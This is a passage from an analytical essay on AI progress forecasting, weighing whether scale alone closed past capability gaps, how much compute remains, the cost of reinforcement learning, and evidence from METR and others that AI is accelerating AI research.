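Only short sums clearly support the strict reading. In most of the other rows, somebody changed how the model was trained or used. As a defender of scale can rightly point out, these changes were simple and worked only on large models. Chain-of-thought prompting on school word problems shows why it is hard to divide the credit between scale and such changes.

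A much larger PaLM with written reasoning steps scored 52 points more than a small one without them, but about 40 of those points came from combining the two changes. Crediting all 40 to scale, or all to the written steps, is a matter of convention.

This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. The closed gaps can still guide a forecast even if scale didn't close them alone, as long as the additional methods were easy to find, and they usually were. Researchers often had the method already and only needed to try it on a strong enough model, as with reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

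The claim that somebody will find the missing piece is about researchers, so it needs different evidence from the claim that the scaling curve will continue. A company can use a scaling curve to predict roughly what prediction error its next model will have, but no such curve predicts when new methods will arrive. In 2021, forecasters predicted a date for competition mathematics that was three years too late because methods arrived sooner than they expected. Methods can just as well arrive later than expected.

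So the second premise is false on the strict reading for most of the record. It holds fairly well on the broad reading if we allow methods known by 2022, and it holds throughout on the loose reading. But almost any history would satisfy the loose reading, so that result is the least informative.

### Different in kind, or only in degree?

The closed gaps share two features that might not carry over to the open ones. First, a model could show each of those abilities in a single session, with its parameters fixed, whereas learning after training must last beyond the session. Second, for most of those abilities, someone could check an answer quickly and exactly, but much of the work people do gives weak or slow feedback, such as an editor's guess about what an audience will like.

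Slow feedback is inconvenient, and it also limits how much information training gets from a given amount of text. A pass-or-fail mark provides at most one bit, however long the attempt was, so the maximum per token is a thousand times lower for a million-token attempt than for a thousand-token one. Partial credit helps, but somebody has to know what deserves it. If success becomes clear only after a month, a model making one attempt at a time gets twelve results a year. A thousand copies working in parallel would get 12,000, but each copy would still have to wait a month before it could build on what the others had found.

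Erdil gave a different reason to expect trouble when he and Besiroglu spoke to Patel in 2025. Most of the famous milestones in AI since 1950, such as chess, involved complex reasoning in a narrow setting. He thought people should therefore have been less surprised when language models learned to reason, and should be slower to conclude that acting in the world would be as easy. When playing Pokémon Red, for example, Claude could get stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, though it could probably have told a stuck player how to get out. Patel answered that Claude only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, but Erdil questioned whether that would be easy.

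Progress in 2026 gives a partial answer, which favours Patel more than Erdil. Within months, models mastered ARC-AGI-3's games, began to improve with practice on EBR-bench and reached time horizons of about a working week on software tasks. None of this should have happened if current methods were unable in principle to close these gaps.

Besiroglu had said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw a model download an arbitrary new game with no online tutorials, play it to the end and reach milestones that people find challenging. Astra's results partly meet this test, but its games take a person only minutes. The one game where models gained only modestly from practice, Earthborne Rangers, is both long and obscure.

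The same results also support the case that the open gaps differ in kind from the closed ones. ARC-AGI-3 clearly shows a player when a level is over, and programs score METR's older tasks. On the requests that employees at OpenAI and Google actually make, Naam's estimates of the 80% horizon were minutes rather than hours. Gains from practice on EBR-bench levelled off after ten games. No result from 2026 brought the amount of text a model needs to learn its first language close to the amount a child hears.

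The important division seems to fall within each new gap, rather than between the new gaps and the closed ones. Models improved quickly on the parts with clear goals and prompt feedback, which resemble the closed gaps, and slowly on the rest. That makes the third premise about half right. Headline claims that AI has learned to learn, or to work for a week, therefore need a second look at how success was judged.

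Progress on METR's tests of judgement is an early sign that AI can also improve at skills where progress has been slow. One small set of tasks is weak evidence, but enough evidence of this kind would decide the question.

### How much scale is left

In the same conversation in April 2025, Besiroglu quantified the fourth premise. He counted about three big advances over the previous ten years: playing complex games such as Go, using language, and reasoning abstractly, including in code and perhaps mathematics. Over roughly the same period, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the computation used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or about three for each advance.

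At that rate, the three or four orders of magnitude of growth in computation he thought were left would be enough for one more advance. But he listed three abilities that might still be missing: staying coherent over very long periods, acting independently, and fully understanding images, sound and text together. Three advances would take nine orders of magnitude, or a billion times the computation of 2025. This is part of why Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work only around 2045, and Besiroglu about five years sooner.

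The calculation is useful because it requires believers in scale to say how much more computation they need. The estimate is fragile, though, because it rests on three advances. Someone who counts code and mathematics separately from reasoning gets five, or one for every two orders of magnitude of computation, which leaves room for nearly two more. The past advances also came about three years apart, so we can't tell from the record whether they depended on computation, time or the number of people working on the problem. If only time mattered, three more would take nine years, until 2034.

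Later progress is harder to reconcile with Besiroglu's view. If training computation kept growing fourfold a year, it grew about ninefold between April 2025 and November 2026, just under one order of magnitude. Over the same period, the 50% horizon on METR's tasks rose from an hour or two to about a working week. He could reasonably answer that clean software tasks are only part of what he meant by long-term coherence. Even so, models gained a large part of that capability, which was at the top of his list, with about a third of the orders of magnitude of computation he thought one advance should take.

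He left out better algorithms, but including them still gives an answer of about one. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the yearly gain in effective compute at about fifteenfold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, when algorithms count as well as chips. That roughly doubles the orders of magnitude still to come, but it also doubles the number that the past advances took, because algorithms were improving before 2025 too.

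Algorithmic progress changes the result only if it continues after spending on chips levels off, or if it speeds up. At the usual threefold gain a year, algorithms alone would take about eleven years to match the combined gain from chips and algorithms behind each of Besiroglu's advances. That estimate assumes researchers can keep finding improvements without ever-larger computers to test them on, which is doubtful.

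In its post, Redwood guesses that ten times as much computation would allow three times as many copies of a model, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking about twenty times higher among human professionals, say 50th best engineer instead of 1,000th. An alternative estimate replaces the change in ranking with a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations, partly because GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on several human exams. The post is openly speculative. A more basic limitation for the open gaps is that the ranking applies to a model that can already do the job, so it doesn't indicate how much computation it takes to acquire a missing ability.

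### What reinforcement learning costs

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life rule for agents, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to use more computation. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Lengthening the model's reasoning a hundredfold raised its score on AIME competition problems from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in the computation used for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take a 10,000-fold increase.

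Ord then compared this with pretraining, which had grown about a hundredfold with each GPT generation. Earlier estimates suggested that matching the benefit of one such step takes about a thousand times more thinking. Reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match that increase in thinking, and so to produce a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The early gains from reinforcement learning were nearly free because companies had been spending so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. Ord estimated that companies had already multiplied their reinforcement learning by about a million while at most doubling the cost of training, and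 that nobody could afford another millionfold increase. He expected room for perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase, after which more of the progress would come from letting models think for longer, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

Amodei's report that scores rise with the logarithm of training time doesn't contradict this. On such a curve, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much training time as the last. Ord's point is about how steep the curve is.

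Ord's arithmetic has held up better than the forecast people drew from it. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now takes up most of the computation for training, so companies can no longer scale it up with little effect on the total. Yet progress over the following year was faster than before. Ord had taken his measurements of a couple of models on a mathematics test from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and he had to assume that companies would keep training in the same way. The companies probably found more efficient methods and more varied tasks, but they have published too little for outsiders to tell how much each contributed. If they did find them, the fourth premise now depends on invention continuing at its recent pace, as well as on chips and power.

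### Whether AI can supply the missing ideas

Some people reply that a shortage of ideas won't last, because AI systems will soon do the research. They may be right about when AGI will come, but they have given up the claim that no new ideas are needed. If an AI discovers a new principle of learning that closes a gap, closing that gap still took a new idea.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's small team spent eleven weeks looking at internal results, computing budgets, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It tentatively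 credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at released models could still see an unchanged trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models make it look like a lasting acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

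According to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected to find this much, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such acceleration in July.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of the rate of progress would imply. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose that chips and algorithms each supplied half of the old rate. If the contribution from chips stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling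 output takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for a smaller effect from AI, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times.

Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because the easy discoveries are made first and each new one takes more work. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve.

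The same square root is a reason for caution, because if computers for experiments stay fixed, a hundredfold increase in research labour produces only ten times the progress. Testing an idea about learning that works only in very large models also requires very large experiments. The equal weights given to labour and experiments are an assumption too. If experiments matter more than labour, the staff must have sped up even more to explain METR's result, and further help from AI will achieve less.

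By contrast, Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and said that some components were being automated while humans remained involved. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to cover AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

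Both statements can be true, since AI might save a great deal of time on debugging without making the whole process much faster if other steps are still slow. But a safety report has to meet a definition of acceleration, while an executive in an interview can use the phrase as he likes, so the report deserves more weight. The difference between Google and Anthropic may be real or may come from how each measured progress, and METR looked closely only at Anthropic.

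Research can also speed up without new ideas. A company could double its rate of progress through thousands of small efficiency gains in code, data and training settings. METR's figures come mostly from tasks with clear answers, where the models were already improving fastest. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly in public models too, but are also getting harder to measure.

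There is some reason to expect more than small savings. Models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, which takes originality by any ordinary standard. Machine learning also has quicker feedback than most sciences, since a researcher can try a new training rule on a small network in an afternoon and see whether the error falls. Quick feedback suits the methods that have worked so far, but those methods are less suited to developing a system that keeps learning for months, because each experiment takes months and many ideas that looked promising in small networks have failed in large ones.
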